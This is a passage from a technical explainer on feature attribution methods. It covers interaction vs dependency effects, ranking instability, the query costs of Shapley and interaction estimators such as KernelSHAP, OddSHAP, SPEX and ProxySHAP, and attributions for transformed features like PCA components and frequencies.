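Dep = Var(E[g1 | other features]) + Var(E[g2 | feature]) + 2 Cov(g1, g2).

The two variances measure how well each side can predict the other's effect, and they always reduce the score. The covariance can reduce or increase it.

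König and colleagues illustrate this with exam points. In the table, each feature is on for half the students. The features agree for 75% of students in the rows with a positive correlation and for 25% in the row with a negative one.

| Points | Correlation | x1 alone | x2 alone | Interaction | Effect of dependencies | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x1 + 4x2 | positive | 9 | 9 | 0 | −6 | 12 |
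| 4x1 + 2x2 | negative | 2.25 | 0 | 0 | +0.75 | 3 |
| 8(x1 or x2) − 1 | positive | 9 | 9 | +3 | −6 | 15 |

In the second row, x1 stands for doing the homework and x2 for attending a review session. The session adds two points, but students who attend it are less likely to have done the homework, so attendees and non-attendees have the same average score. Attendance therefore helps predict a student's score only when we also know whether the student did the homework.

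Predictive power alone can't separate the effects of interactions from those of dependencies between features. In Y = x1 + x2 with independent standard normal features, and in Y = x1 + x2 + √6·x1x2 with standard normal features whose correlation is 0.5, each feature alone explains 50% of the variance and the two together explain all of it. Any score that uses only the predictive power of different sets of features, such as LOCO, is therefore the same in both cases, even though in the second the interaction adds 26% and the dependencies remove 26%.

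On data about 6,496 wines, LOCO gave citric acid a score near zero. DIP showed that citric acid was one of the best single predictors of quality but largely redundant with other features, mainly volatile acidity. Residual sugar had a high LOCO score because sugar and density rise together but have opposite effects on quality, so each masks the other's effect unless the model includes both. For house prices in California, the high scores of longitude and latitude came mostly from interactions, which makes sense because it takes both coordinates to identify a place.

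We can't work out the contribution of dependencies from the correlation between features. König and colleagues give an example where the features are two-digit numbers that share their first digit, and Y is the sum of their last digits. The features are strongly correlated, but their last digits are independent, so the dependencies contribute nothing.

DIP needs only three additional fitted models to explain one LOCO score. But it assumes that these models predict nearly as well as possible, and it describes the data rather than any particular model.

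### Why no ranking satisfies everyone

Many users want only a ranking of features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can have all of the following properties when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated:

- **Faithful:** if a model's attributions give feature j a higher score than feature k, the ranking places j above k.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
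- **Complete:** the ranking decides every pair, without ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness of attributions.)

The theorem assumes what Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property: for any two features j and k in a correlated group, one possible model gives j the higher score and another gives k the higher score. In the proof, a complete ranking must place one of the two features above the other, say j above k. Because the ranking is stable, it also places j above k for the model that gives k the higher score, so it is not faithful to that model.

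The assumption doesn't formally require the two models to be equally accurate. Equal accuracy comes from a separate symmetry argument. If swapping two features leaves the data distribution unchanged, then swapping their roles in any model gives another model with the same expected error and the two features' scores exchanged. The running example with the copied input is an extreme case. One version uses x1 and the other uses x4, their outputs agree on all real data, and marginal Shapley values rank the two features in opposite orders. Conditional averaging gives both features the same score in both versions, which is consistent but provides no reason to rank either first.

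The theorem follows almost directly from its assumption, so its practical importance depends on how often retraining changes feature rankings. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Two independently trained models should rank a pair of interchangeable features in opposite orders half the time, and on a breast cancer dataset they did so 48% of the time.

Their formulas for the size of the effect are much less reliable. For boosted trees, the predicted score of the favoured feature is 1/(1 − r²) times the other's, or 5.3 times at r = 0.9. When they counted how often the trees split on each feature, the ratio was 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees of depth three.

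There are several ways out, and each gives up one of the properties or the assumption:

- We can give up stability and explain only the model in use. The ranking may be entirely correct for that model, but it could change after retraining.
- We can give up completeness and allow ties. Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models with different random seeds and averaging their attributions. If the average difference between two features is less than 1.96 standard errors, we treat them as tied.
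- We can avoid the assumption, for example by using a deterministic procedure that always produces the same model. This makes the ranking reproducible, but the choice between interchangeable features is still arbitrary.

Treating the correlated features as one group can also help. In the example with the copied input, the group {x1, x4} gets 0.375 in both versions of the model if we always draw the two inputs together.

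The number of models needed for averaging depends on how close two features' attribution scores are. Caraker and colleagues give the formula 2.71σ²/Δ², where Δ is the true average difference between the scores and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. This gives 11 models when Δ is half of σ and 271 when it is a tenth of σ.

Averaging over many models also changes what the attributions describe. If the lender's deployed model uses only x4, the average may still give x1 half the credit, even though x1 did not influence the decision an applicant wants explained.

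## How many model queries do the estimates need?

The running example has only eight possible inputs, so we could work out its Shapley values and interactions exactly. In general, exact Shapley values require the value function for every subset of the features, and n features have 2^n subsets. The number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2, grows much more slowly:

| Features | Subsets | Pairs | Queries to test every pair once |
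|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 190 | 211 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | 4,950 | 5,051 |
| 1,000 | about 1.1 × 10^301 | 499,500 | 500,501 |

The last column is for the four-query test with all other features at their baseline values. Testing every pair this way takes one query for the baseline, one for each feature alone and one for each pair. At a tenth of a second per query, exact Shapley values for 20 features would take 29 hours. Testing every pair of 1,000 features would take 14 hours and cover only one context.

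These figures assume that removed features take fixed baseline values, such as a mask in place of a word. If we average over 50 background rows instead, each subset takes 50 queries. To keep the count simple, we set removed features in the running example to 0 in this section. At (1, 1, 1), the value function v(S) is then the output when only the features in S are on, and each of the three features has a Shapley value of 1/2.

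Some models have a structure that makes Shapley values easier to calculate. TreeSHAP, for example, calculates them exactly for decision trees from their branches. The methods below need only queries to the model.

### KernelSHAP

One way to estimate Shapley values is to reveal the features in a few random orders and average the credits. Each order takes n + 1 queries. In the running example, the order x1, x2, x3 gives credits of 0, 1 and 0.5, so an estimate from a single order can be far from the Shapley values.

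KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses each query to improve the scores of all features. It uses the weighted regression that Faith-Shap extends to pairs, but scores only single features. These scores must add up to v(all) − v(∅). The weights are largest for very small and very large subsets. With 100 features, a subset of one feature has 98 times the weight of a subset of two.

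Fitting this regression to all subsets gives the exact Shapley values. KernelSHAP fits it to a random sample of subsets and corrects the weights for how likely each subset was to be drawn. LeverageSHAP, a newer version, draws every subset size equally often, which usually gives more accurate results.

### Why complements help

Suppose we sample {x1} and {x1, x2} in the running example. Their values are 0 and 1, so the regression gives x1 a score of 0, x2 a score of 1 and x3 a score of 0.5. If we add the complements of the two subsets, {x2, x3} and {x3}, which both have a value of 0.5, all three scores equal the correct value of 0.5.

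The improvement comes from the regression averaging two measurements of the total score of the features in S. The value of S shows how much the output rises when we add these features to the baseline, and the value of the complement shows how much it falls when we remove them from the full input.

If S contains one member of an interacting pair, adding S to the baseline produces none of the interaction, while removing S from the full input eliminates all of it. The average of these two effects is half the interaction, which is the share the Shapley value gives to one member of a pair. If S contains one member of a three-way interaction, the average is still half, but the Shapley value gives that member a third.

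*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) proves that KernelSHAP with complements gives exactly the same Shapley values as a regression that also includes a coefficient for every pair of features, provided that the sample is large enough to fit the pairs. KernelSHAP with complements is therefore exact if no interaction involves more than two features, a special case that Mayer and Wüthrich proved in 2025. With 100 features, the larger regression has 5,050 coefficients, while KernelSHAP needs only 100.

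PolySHAP adds coefficients for larger interactions to the regression, then divides each one equally among the features involved. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco tested it on 15 tasks with 8 to 101 features and up to 20,000 queries. Including triples often reduced the error substantially when there were few features. With 60 or more features, the gains were modest because the regression could include only a few of the triples, of which there are 161,700 among 100 features.

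### Only half of the value function matters

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why complements help whatever the interactions. They split the value function into an even part, which is the same for a subset and its complement, and an odd part, which changes sign:

v_odd(S) = [v(S) − v(complement of S)] / 2.

The Shapley values depend only on the odd part. Suppose v is even, so every subset has the same value as its complement. Adding feature i to a subset S that doesn't contain it changes the value from v(S) to v(S ∪ {i}). Adding i to the complement of S ∪ {i} gives the complement of S, so the value changes from v(S ∪ {i}) to v(S). These opposite changes have the same weight in the Shapley formula, so they cancel.

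Sampling each set together with its complement separates the odd and even parts, so errors in fitting the even part no longer affect the scores. The parity function of a set is odd if the set has an odd number of features and even otherwise. Adding all pairs to a regression on single features therefore doesn't change the Shapley values, and neither does adding all sets of four to a regression with triples. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco had observed the result for sets of four in experiments, and the later paper proves it.

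The paper's estimator, OddSHAP, leaves out the even terms. It fits a set of decision trees to the queries to find the largest parity functions with an odd number of features, then runs a regression on these and the single features. By default, it uses one term for every ten queries.

The table shows the mean squared errors with roughly 100 queries per feature. RegressionMSR also fits decision trees, then corrects their Shapley values for the differences between the trees and the model. The outputs have different scales, so the errors are comparable only within a row.

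| Task | Features | LeverageSHAP (× 10⁻⁶) | RegressionMSR (× 10⁻⁶) | OddSHAP (× 10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 14 | 77 | 31 | 46 |
| Images | 16 | 35 | 10 | 13 |
| Cancer data | 30 | 32 | 300 | 4.2 |
| Artificial data (IL60) | 60 | 26 | 9.7 | 1.6 |
| Health survey | 79 | 620 | 240 | 58 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank of the 11 methods in the full comparison, although RegressionMSR was slightly better on film reviews and images. With 10,000 queries, OddSHAP's error was 6 to 62 times smaller than LeverageSHAP's. Adding too many interactions made the estimates worse again because the regression started to fit noise.

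The comparison also included a method that treats interactions of five or more features as zero. Its error was about 15% of OddSHAP's on the cancer data, where the model consisted of decision trees, but 35 to 41 times OddSHAP's on film reviews and images, where the models were neural networks. Interactions of five or more features therefore seem to matter much more in these networks than in the decision trees.

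### Choosing the next query

All these estimators choose their queries without using the model's outputs. *ShaplEIG* (2026) instead keeps a statistical model of the value function and picks the next query that should most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values. This saves queries, but the calculations between queries can take hours or days.

*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) reduces this extra work by a factor of up to 1,634, partly by modelling only the odd part. In the paper's November 2026 tests, choosing queries this way was on average more accurate than fixed sampling for the same total computing time, when each query took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand queries were enough. For faster models, it can be better to use the time for more queries.

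### SPEX: finding interactions without listing them

Finding interactions is harder than estimating one score per feature, because 100 inputs form about 79 million sets of up to five. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that finds large interactions among about 1,000 inputs without checking every possible set.

SPEX treats the model's output as a function of a mask m, a list of ones and zeros for the inputs we keep and remove. It writes this function as a sum of parity functions:

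v(m) = ΣS F(S) × (−1)^(number of kept inputs in S).

The coefficients F(S) are the function's Fourier transform. As we saw, the running example has only five that aren't zero: the constant, −1/4 for each single feature and 1/4 for {x1, x2}. SPEX assumes that the transform is sparse, meaning that only a few coefficients are far from zero, and that these mostly belong to small sets. It searches for them as follows:

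1. Choose b random masks and combine them in every possible way to get 2^b masks. Query the model on all of them.
2. Calculate the Fourier transform of these 2^b answers. This gives 2^b totals, each of which adds up many of the original coefficients. Because the transform is sparse, many totals contain only one large coefficient.
3. Flip the same few inputs in every mask and query again. F(S) changes sign if S contains an odd number of the flipped inputs. The pattern of signs over several rounds of flips identifies S.
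4. Subtract each coefficient from the totals that contain it. If a total contained two large coefficients, only one may now remain, so we can identify that one too. Repeat until the search finds nothing new.

To apply the first three steps to the running example, suppose we query only the masks in which x1 and x3 switch together: (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The outputs are 0, 0.5, 0 and 1.5. In their transform, the coefficients for {x1, x2} and {x2, x3} add up to 0.25, and those for {x1} and {x3} add up to −0.5.

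Flipping x3 in each mask changes the outputs to 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The first total is still 0.25, so the coefficient belongs to {x1, x2}. If it belonged to {x2, x3}, the total would now be −0.25. The second total changes from −0.5 to 0. With a single coefficient, it would be either −0.5 or 0.5, so {x1} and {x3} must both have nonzero coefficients.

With many inputs, the main difficulty is recognising the sign pattern despite the noise that small coefficients add to every total. SPEX uses a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code that digital communication systems use to recover messages when some bits arrive wrong. It chooses the flips with this code so that different sets give clearly different patterns. About 5 log2 n rounds are enough to identify sets of up to five inputs.

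For 93 to 215 inputs, the main experiments used three groups of 256 masks, plus 40 flipped versions of each mask, for a total of 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 queries. A smaller setting with 64 masks per group used 7,872. A later paper by some of the same researchers gives a rough figure of 20,000 queries for 100 inputs. For 1,000 inputs, the main setting takes 43,008 queries, only about a third more than for 100.

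### How well does SPEX predict the model?

Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness by predicting the model's output on 10,000 new random masks for each text. The score is R², the share of the variation in the output that the explanation predicts. They used three kinds of text:

- film reviews, with words as inputs and a small sentiment classifier
- questions about several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA), with sentences as inputs and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters
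- questions that require counting or arithmetic (DROP), with words as inputs and the same Llama model

The table compares SPEX with the best method that gives only one score per input:

| Text | Inputs | SPEX | Best additive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 128–255 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
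| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

SPEX was clearly more faithful, but on the longest DROP texts it still left 45% of the variation unexplained. Its explanations were short, averaging 82 coefficients for the longest reviews, far fewer than the number of words. On texts short enough to list all the pairs, some methods that did so were about as faithful as SPEX.

The Shapley values from KernelSHAP had an R² below zero on most of the long texts, which is worse than always predicting the average. They may still be correct as Shapley values, because those have to add up to the output for the full text, whereas the random masks removed about half of the inputs.

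HotpotQA includes human labels for the sentences that contain the answer. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than other interaction methods did, and in one 128-sentence text, its strongest three-way interaction was exactly the three labelled sentences.

Interactions can also help to explain a model's mistake. GPT-4o mini usually gave the wrong answer to a modified trolley problem in which the trolley was heading away from the five people. Using SPEX, Kang and colleagues found that the combination of both uses of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model towards the wrong answer. They suggest that the model was overfitted to the usual version of the problem.

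A small Llama model also did badly, with 11.8% accuracy. For this model, SPEX gave negative scores to many words in a final sentence that warned of physical strain from pulling the lever. Deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though the correct answer was to leave the lever alone and the warning was another reason to do so.

### ProxySPEX: learning the interactions with trees

Tens of thousands of queries can be impractical for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number by using another pattern. When a set of inputs has a large interaction, smaller sets of those same inputs usually do too. They checked this on 20 film reviews and captioned images. For each set with a large coefficient, they removed one input at a time and found that more than 80% of the smaller sets also had large coefficients.

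Boosted decision trees are good at learning functions with this structure. Each tree checks whether particular inputs are present, one after another, and each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. ProxySPEX queries the model on random masks, fits boosted trees to the outputs and calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients. It then keeps the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough in two of the tasks.

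The method calculates the coefficients from the leaves of each tree upward. At a split on xi, let L(S) and R(S) be the coefficients of S from the branches with xi off and on. After the split, the coefficient of S is [L(S) + R(S)]/2, and the coefficient of S with xi added is [L(S) − R(S)]/2.

For example, a tree for the threshold unit in the running example could split on x1 and then, when x1 is on, split on x2. The x2 split has outputs of 0 and 1, so its coefficients are 1/2 for the empty set and −1/2 for {x2}. Combining these with the output of 0 when x1 is off gives the correct coefficients of the AND: 1/4 for the empty set, −1/4 for {x1}, −1/4 for {x2} and 1/4 for {x1, x2}.

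In tests on film reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth of SPEX's queries to reach the same faithfulness. It was only about three times faster on reviews and five times faster on images, because fitting the trees also takes time. On these two tasks plus HotpotQA and DROP, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO, a regression that gives each input one score and sets many scores to zero. With the same limited number of queries, SPEX identified influential inputs better than LASSO only on film reviews.

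### Training data and attention heads as features

The same method can treat training examples or parts of a model as features. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues used it to study how the 50,000 training images in the CIFAR-10 dataset affect an image classifier. Here, a query means training a new model on a random half of the images and measuring how clearly it favours the correct class for a test image. The researchers used 300,000 such models from earlier work.

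For 60 test images, ProxySPEX found two kinds of interactions between training images. Some pairs were near-duplicates, so having both added little. Other pairs, often from different classes, helped the model separate classes only when both images were present. These examples are plausible, but the researchers didn't test them by removing the images and retraining the model.

The experiment on attention heads is a stronger test. The researchers took 96 heads from three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, switched off 5,000 random combinations of them and measured accuracy on 120 questions about US history. This took about two and a half hours. They used the estimated interactions to decide which heads to keep, and tested the reduced models on the remaining 111 questions.

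For early, middle and late layers, the heads ProxySPEX chose gave higher accuracy than the heads LASSO chose or the best of 5,000 random combinations. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in later layers.

*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), a November review, points out that SPEX has been tried on only a handful of datasets. It also questions whether people find logical combinations of words easy to use as explanations, since the human labels in these tests are simple lists.

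### Correcting the trees

An explanation based on trees describes the trees exactly, but the trees may not match the model. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, therefore add an optional correction. Their method, ProxySHAP, calculates the interactions of the fitted trees and then estimates the interactions in the remaining errors:

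interaction in the model = interaction in the trees + interaction in the errors.

This works because the indices are linear. In the running example, the true interaction between x1 and x2 is 1. If the trees give an interaction of 0.8, the errors contain the remaining 0.2, and we can estimate it from the same queries.

ProxySHAP can estimate Shapley and Banzhaf interactions. The Banzhaf interaction index averages the mixed difference over all contexts with equal weight. It equals the Fourier coefficient F(S) multiplied by (−2)^|S|, so for x1 and x2 it is 4 × 1/4 = 1. ProxySHAP calculates either index directly from the trees' leaves. For deep trees, this is much faster than ProxySPEX's method, which calculates Fourier coefficients first and whose running time can grow as 4^d for trees of depth d.

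The researchers compared ProxySHAP with ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, a version of KernelSHAP for interactions, on 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs. Previously, ProxySPEX was the best method with few queries and KernelSHAP-IQ was the best with many. ProxySHAP had lower errors in both cases, often by orders of magnitude. Many of the models for tabular data were boosted trees, which favours a method that fits trees, but ProxySHAP also did well on neural networks.

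The correction removes the trees' systematic error but doesn't always help, because it adds random error that grows quickly with the number of features and the size of the interactions. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features. With more, the number of queries should be much larger than n^(k−1), where n is the number of features and k is the size of the largest interactions. For triples among 100 features, that means far more than 10,000 queries.

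The uncorrected version works with more than 1,000 features. The researchers used it to explain how CLIP, a model that matches images with text, scored 200 image–caption pairs. The uncorrected version gave better explanations than ProxySPEX and an earlier regression method. Adding the correction made it take about ten times as long and didn't improve the explanations.

### When is the output sparse?

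Even for a sparse function, there is a lower bound on the number of queries needed to identify its interactions. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (2026) derives one for sums of s AND terms with up to d inputs each and whole-number coefficients from 1 to s. With 1,000 inputs, 100 terms and up to five inputs per term, identifying the function takes at least 3,822 bits of information. Each output is a whole number from 0 to 10,000, so a query provides at most 13.3 bits. A deterministic method therefore needs at least 288 queries in the worst case. SPEX uses 43,008 queries, so there may be room for improvement, although it solves a different problem, with noise and parity functions.

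There is good evidence that language models' outputs are often sparse. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that the largest 3% to 5% of interactions could reproduce the outputs on all masked versions of a prompt with little error. With ten inputs, 3% would be about 31 of the 1,024 possible sets. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports similar results for several models and datasets. However, checking every masked version of a prompt is only possible when the prompt has few inputs.

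Ren and colleagues have also proved that interactions are sparse under certain conditions. One condition, according to *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026), is that adding inputs provides more evidence for the prediction on average. Another rules out outputs dominated by many interactions among very large numbers of inputs. A model that checks whether a long string of bits has an even number of ones violates the first condition, because seeing only some of the bits provides no evidence about the answer.

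SPEX would probably miss that function, even though it is sparse, with just one parity coefficient, because SPEX's usual settings are for sets of up to about five inputs. ProxySPEX would also have trouble, because the first split of a tree depends on the effects of single inputs, and this function has none. In a simulation with ten interactions of five inputs each and no smaller ones, boosted trees did poorly.

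What a method returns when its assumptions fail depends on how it works:

- **SPEX** finds several large coefficients in most totals and can't separate them, so it may return only a few interactions or the wrong ones.
- **ProxySPEX and the uncorrected ProxySHAP** return the interactions of the trees, even if the trees predict the model badly.
- **KernelSHAP, PolySHAP and OddSHAP** still approach the true Shapley values as the sample approaches all 2^n subsets, but with a realistic number of queries the errors can be large. The scores always satisfy completeness because the regression forces them to, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual scores are accurate.

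Checking the predictions on new random masks reveals many of these failures, but not all. Suppose a model outputs the AND of ten inputs plus half of an eleventh. If we keep each input with a probability of one half, the first ten are all present in only one of 1,024 masks, so an explanation that leaves out the AND would still have an R² of about 0.985. But when all eleven inputs are present, it would predict about 0.5, while the model outputs 1.5. We should also compare the explanation with the model on the original input and on versions with only a few inputs removed.

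## How can effects be stated in features the model does not take as input?

A query changes the model's inputs, but people often want to know the effects of features that are not inputs. For example, a speech classifier takes thousands of air-pressure readings, but an engineer wants to know which pitches matter. Users of a face classifier ask about smiles and hats rather than the pixels it takes as input.

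When a transformation T turns the features into the model's input, we can change the features directly. In other cases, T calculates the features from the model's input. To change a feature then, we need an input that produces the new value, and finding one requires an inverse of T or a substitute for it.

### Querying the whole pipeline

If a model f takes T(x) as input, the pipeline f(T(x)) is a function of the raw inputs x. We can therefore measure the effects of the raw inputs by changing x, applying T, running f and comparing the outputs. This works even when T maps different inputs to the same value. Suppose T replaces x1 and x2 in the running example with their sum, and f computes ReLU(sum − 1) + x3/2. T sends (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the same value, but every effect of x1 and x2 is the same as before.

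*A New Framework for Multi-Line Analysis Combined Kernel PCA and Kernel SHAP* (2026) uses this approach on radio observations of the galaxy NGC 1068. At each position on the map, the inputs are the intensities of several molecular lines (radio emissions at frequencies typical of particular molecules). Kernel PCA turns them into a score

y(x) = Σj aj exp(−γ‖x − xj‖²),

which is a weighted sum of the position's similarities to all the positions xj in the data. It would be hard to work back from such a score to the line intensities, but KernelSHAP only has to run the formula forward on changed intensities. Repeating this for every position shows how much each molecular line contributes to the whole map.

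The pipeline we explain should be the one in use. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept an income classifier fixed but grouped ages into 12 ranges before calculating SHAP scores. For one person, age dropped from the most important feature to the fifth. An unusual age can look typical once it shares a range with common ones. If a lender's model takes exact ages, an explanation based on age ranges describes a pipeline the lender doesn't run and could hide the role of age.

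Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021) prove in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* that conditional Shapley values stay the same if we transform each feature separately with a smooth, invertible function and rewrite the model to give the same predictions from the transformed features. Taking the logarithm of a positive income is one such transformation. Grouping ages isn't invertible, so the result doesn't cover it.

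### One variable in several columns

Most models can't take a category such as "red" directly. One-hot encoding gives each category its own column, which is 1 if the category applies and 0 otherwise. SHAP then produces one score per column. Many analysts add these scores to get one for the original variable, as Hwang and colleagues do for race.

The sum of the columns' Shapley values is generally not the Shapley value of the variable they encode. Suppose we encode x2 in the running example as two columns, "x2 is on" and "x2 is off". At (1, 1, 1), x1 adds 0.5 if we already know x2 and 0.25 if we don't, so its score was 0.375 when x2 was one feature. With two columns and conditional averaging, we know x2 once we know either column, and at least one of them comes before x1 in two thirds of the orders instead of half. The score of x1 rises to 0.417, so less is left for x2.

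Marginal averaging can also change the scores in the opposite direction. Suppose the model is a decision tree that treats x2 as on only if the first column is 1 and the second is 0. Knowing only one column then doesn't help, because marginal averaging still draws the other from the whole dataset. So x1 adds 0.5 only if both columns come before it, which happens in a third of the orders.

| How we treat x2 at (1, 1, 1) | x1 | x2, total | x3 |
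|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Two columns, conditional averaging | 0.417 | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| Two columns, marginal averaging, tree that checks both | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0.25 |

The model's outputs on real inputs are the same in all three rows. Even the score of x1 changes, although we only re-encoded x2.

Amoukou and colleagues found much larger differences in a simulation with one categorical and three continuous variables. For one observation, the scores changed sign depending on the encoding, and often had the opposite sign to the correct score. The errors were large for almost all of the 1,000 observations.

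The solution is to reveal all the columns of a variable together. Amoukou and colleagues prove that this gives the Shapley value of the original variable and leaves the other features' scores unchanged. *groupShapley* (2021) does the same for any group of features. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls adding up the column scores a common misconception and recommends instead the Owen value, which considers only orders in which each variable's columns are next to one another. It gives each column its own score, and these scores do add up to the variable's Shapley value.

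### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces features with weighted sums of them, called components. The weights are called loadings. The first component is the direction in which the data vary most, and each later one is the direction with the most remaining variance at right angles to the earlier ones. Analysts often keep only the first few components and train a model on those.

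*Principal Components for Neural Network Initialization* (Nguyen, Phan et al., 2025) discusses how to trace such a model's output back to the original features. If z = Wᵀ(x − μ), where W contains the loadings and μ the feature averages, then by the chain rule the gradient with respect to x is exactly W times the gradient with respect to z, even if W has no inverse. If the model is linear in the components, multiplying the vector of component coefficients by W gives the exact coefficient of every original feature.

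Other attribution scores are harder to convert. We can split each component's score among the original features in proportion to their loadings, but this ignores the features' values. Suppose a model receives only the sum s = x1 + x2 and computes ReLU(s − 1), with independent inputs as before. At (1, 0), the output is 0 and the average output is 0.25, so s gets a score of −0.25. Because the loadings are equal, x1 and x2 get −0.125 each. If we compute Shapley values for the whole pipeline instead, x1 gets 0.125 and x2 gets −0.375. Both pairs of scores sum to −0.25, but splitting the score by loadings gives x1 the wrong sign.

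A deployed PCA pipeline keeps its loadings fixed, so we can change the original features and query it like any other model. Nguyen and colleagues object that changing these features would also change the principal components, but this is only true if we refit PCA after every change. They suggest making PCA the first layer of a neural network, so that ordinary attribution methods apply to the original features. The network computes the same function as the separate pipeline if this layer stays frozen, but if training later adjusts it, as in their main procedure, the explanation describes a different model.

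PCA can also discard components that matter for the outcome, because it chooses which components to keep by how much the inputs vary. If x1 and x2 agree in 75% of rows, their sum accounts for 75% of the variance and their difference for 25%. Suppose we keep only the sum, but the outcome is x1 − x2. The model then can't predict the outcome. Attributions for the pipeline will correctly show that the model doesn't use the difference, but they can't show that the outcome depends on it.

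Sometimes we want to explain the part of the input that the transformation discards. Systems that detect anomalies with PCA reconstruct each input from the kept components and raise an alarm if the error is large. If only the sum is kept, (1, 0) is reconstructed as (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5. Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, divides the reconstruction error among the original features. Because features in these applications are usually correlated, Takeishi uses a probabilistic version of PCA to calculate exactly the conditional averages needed for the Shapley values.

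### Putting an inverse before the model

In the second case, the model f takes x and we want effects in terms of s = T(x). If T has an inverse, we can define f′(s) = f(T⁻¹(s)), which converts s back into x and runs the model on it. f′ gives the same outputs as f, and we can apply any attribution method to it.

For the running example, let s = x1 + x2 and d = x1 − x2. The inverse is x1 = (s + d)/2 and x2 = (s − d)/2, and the function becomes ReLU(s − 1) + x3/2. Between (x1, x2, x3) = (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), s gets a score of 1, d gets 0 and x3 gets 0.5. The interaction between x1 and x2 is now the effect of the single feature s.

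The effect of a new feature is defined only once we choose the other new features, because they determine what stays fixed. Suppose a model outputs x1, and let s = x1 + x2 and d = x1 − x2. With s and d as features, the output is (s + d)/2, so raising s by 1 while holding d fixed raises the output by 0.5. With s and x1 as features, s has no effect, because changing s while holding x1 fixed changes only x2.

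An inverse also doesn't guarantee realistic inputs. Changing s to 1 while d stays at 0 gives (0.5, 0.5), which never occurs in the example. Similarly, removing one frequency from a recording gives a valid signal, but perhaps one unlike anything in the training data.

In *Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology*, Singh, Ha and colleagues (2020) call their version of this approach TRIM. It adds a mask that selects which transformed features to score, such as a band of frequencies. They applied it to a network that estimates the density of matter in the universe from simulated maps of mass. The Fourier transform, which writes a signal or image as a sum of waves, let them score the network's use of structures of different sizes. The most important structures were about the size of galaxy clusters, which is physically plausible because clusters are very sensitive to the density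 of matter.

Singh and colleagues tested the approach on random signals for which the right answer was known. They labelled each signal by whether the strength of one randomly chosen frequency was above its median, trained a network on the raw signals, and checked whether each attribution method ranked that frequency first. Over 500 simulated datasets, the error rate was 0.4% for contextual decomposition, which tracks the selected part of the input through the network separately from the rest. The error rate was 3.6% for DeepLIFT, 4.0% for SHAP and 4.2% for integrated gradients. However, the task had only one relevant feature, and the transformation to frequencies had an exact inverse.

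Singh and colleagues note that when the inverse is only approximate, the explanation may also need the residual, the difference between the original input and its reconstruction. In the PCA example, reconstructing (1, 0) from the sum leaves a residual of (0.5, −0.5). A model that outputs x1 − x2 gives 1 for the original input and 0 for the reconstruction, so its whole output comes from the residual. If we scored only the sum, we would be explaining the model's prediction for the reconstruction instead of its prediction for the original input.

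### Inspection layers for sound and heartbeats

Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, build the same idea into relevance propagation. They add two layers before the model, one that applies T and one that applies its inverse. Together the layers change nothing, but they let us pass relevance one step further back, from the time points to the frequencies. If zkn is what frequency k contributes to the signal xn at time n, and Rn is the relevance of that time point, then

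Rk = Σn (zkn / xn) × Rn.

For example, the signal (3, 1) is the sum of a constant part (2, 2) and an alternating part (1, −1). If the first time point has relevance 3 and the second has 0, the constant part gets 2/3 × 3 = 2 and the alternating part gets 1/3 × 3 = 1, so the total is still 3. As with the basic rule for other layers, the shares become unstable when the denominator, xn, is close to zero.

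Vielhaben and colleagues trained a network to detect four particular frequencies in artificial signals. They measured the share of total positive relevance assigned to these frequencies, so a perfect score would be 1. Relevance propagation scored 0.94 with little noise and 0.80 with strong noise, while plain gradients scored 0.51 and 0.46. Gradient times input and integrated gradients did as well as relevance propagation because the network was nearly linear.

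The new features also revealed a flaw that was hard to see in the time domain. Vielhaben and colleagues added background noise to the training recordings of the spoken digit "zero". The model then classified 98% of noisy recordings as zero, whatever the digit. In the time domain, the relevance was spread over the whole recording, much as it was for a normal model, but in the frequency domain it was concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was. They found a similar problem in a heartbeat classifier that nobody had tampered with. A cardiologist would look at the shape of the beat, but for 44.3% of the test samples the most relevant frequency was zero, which is the average level of the signal.

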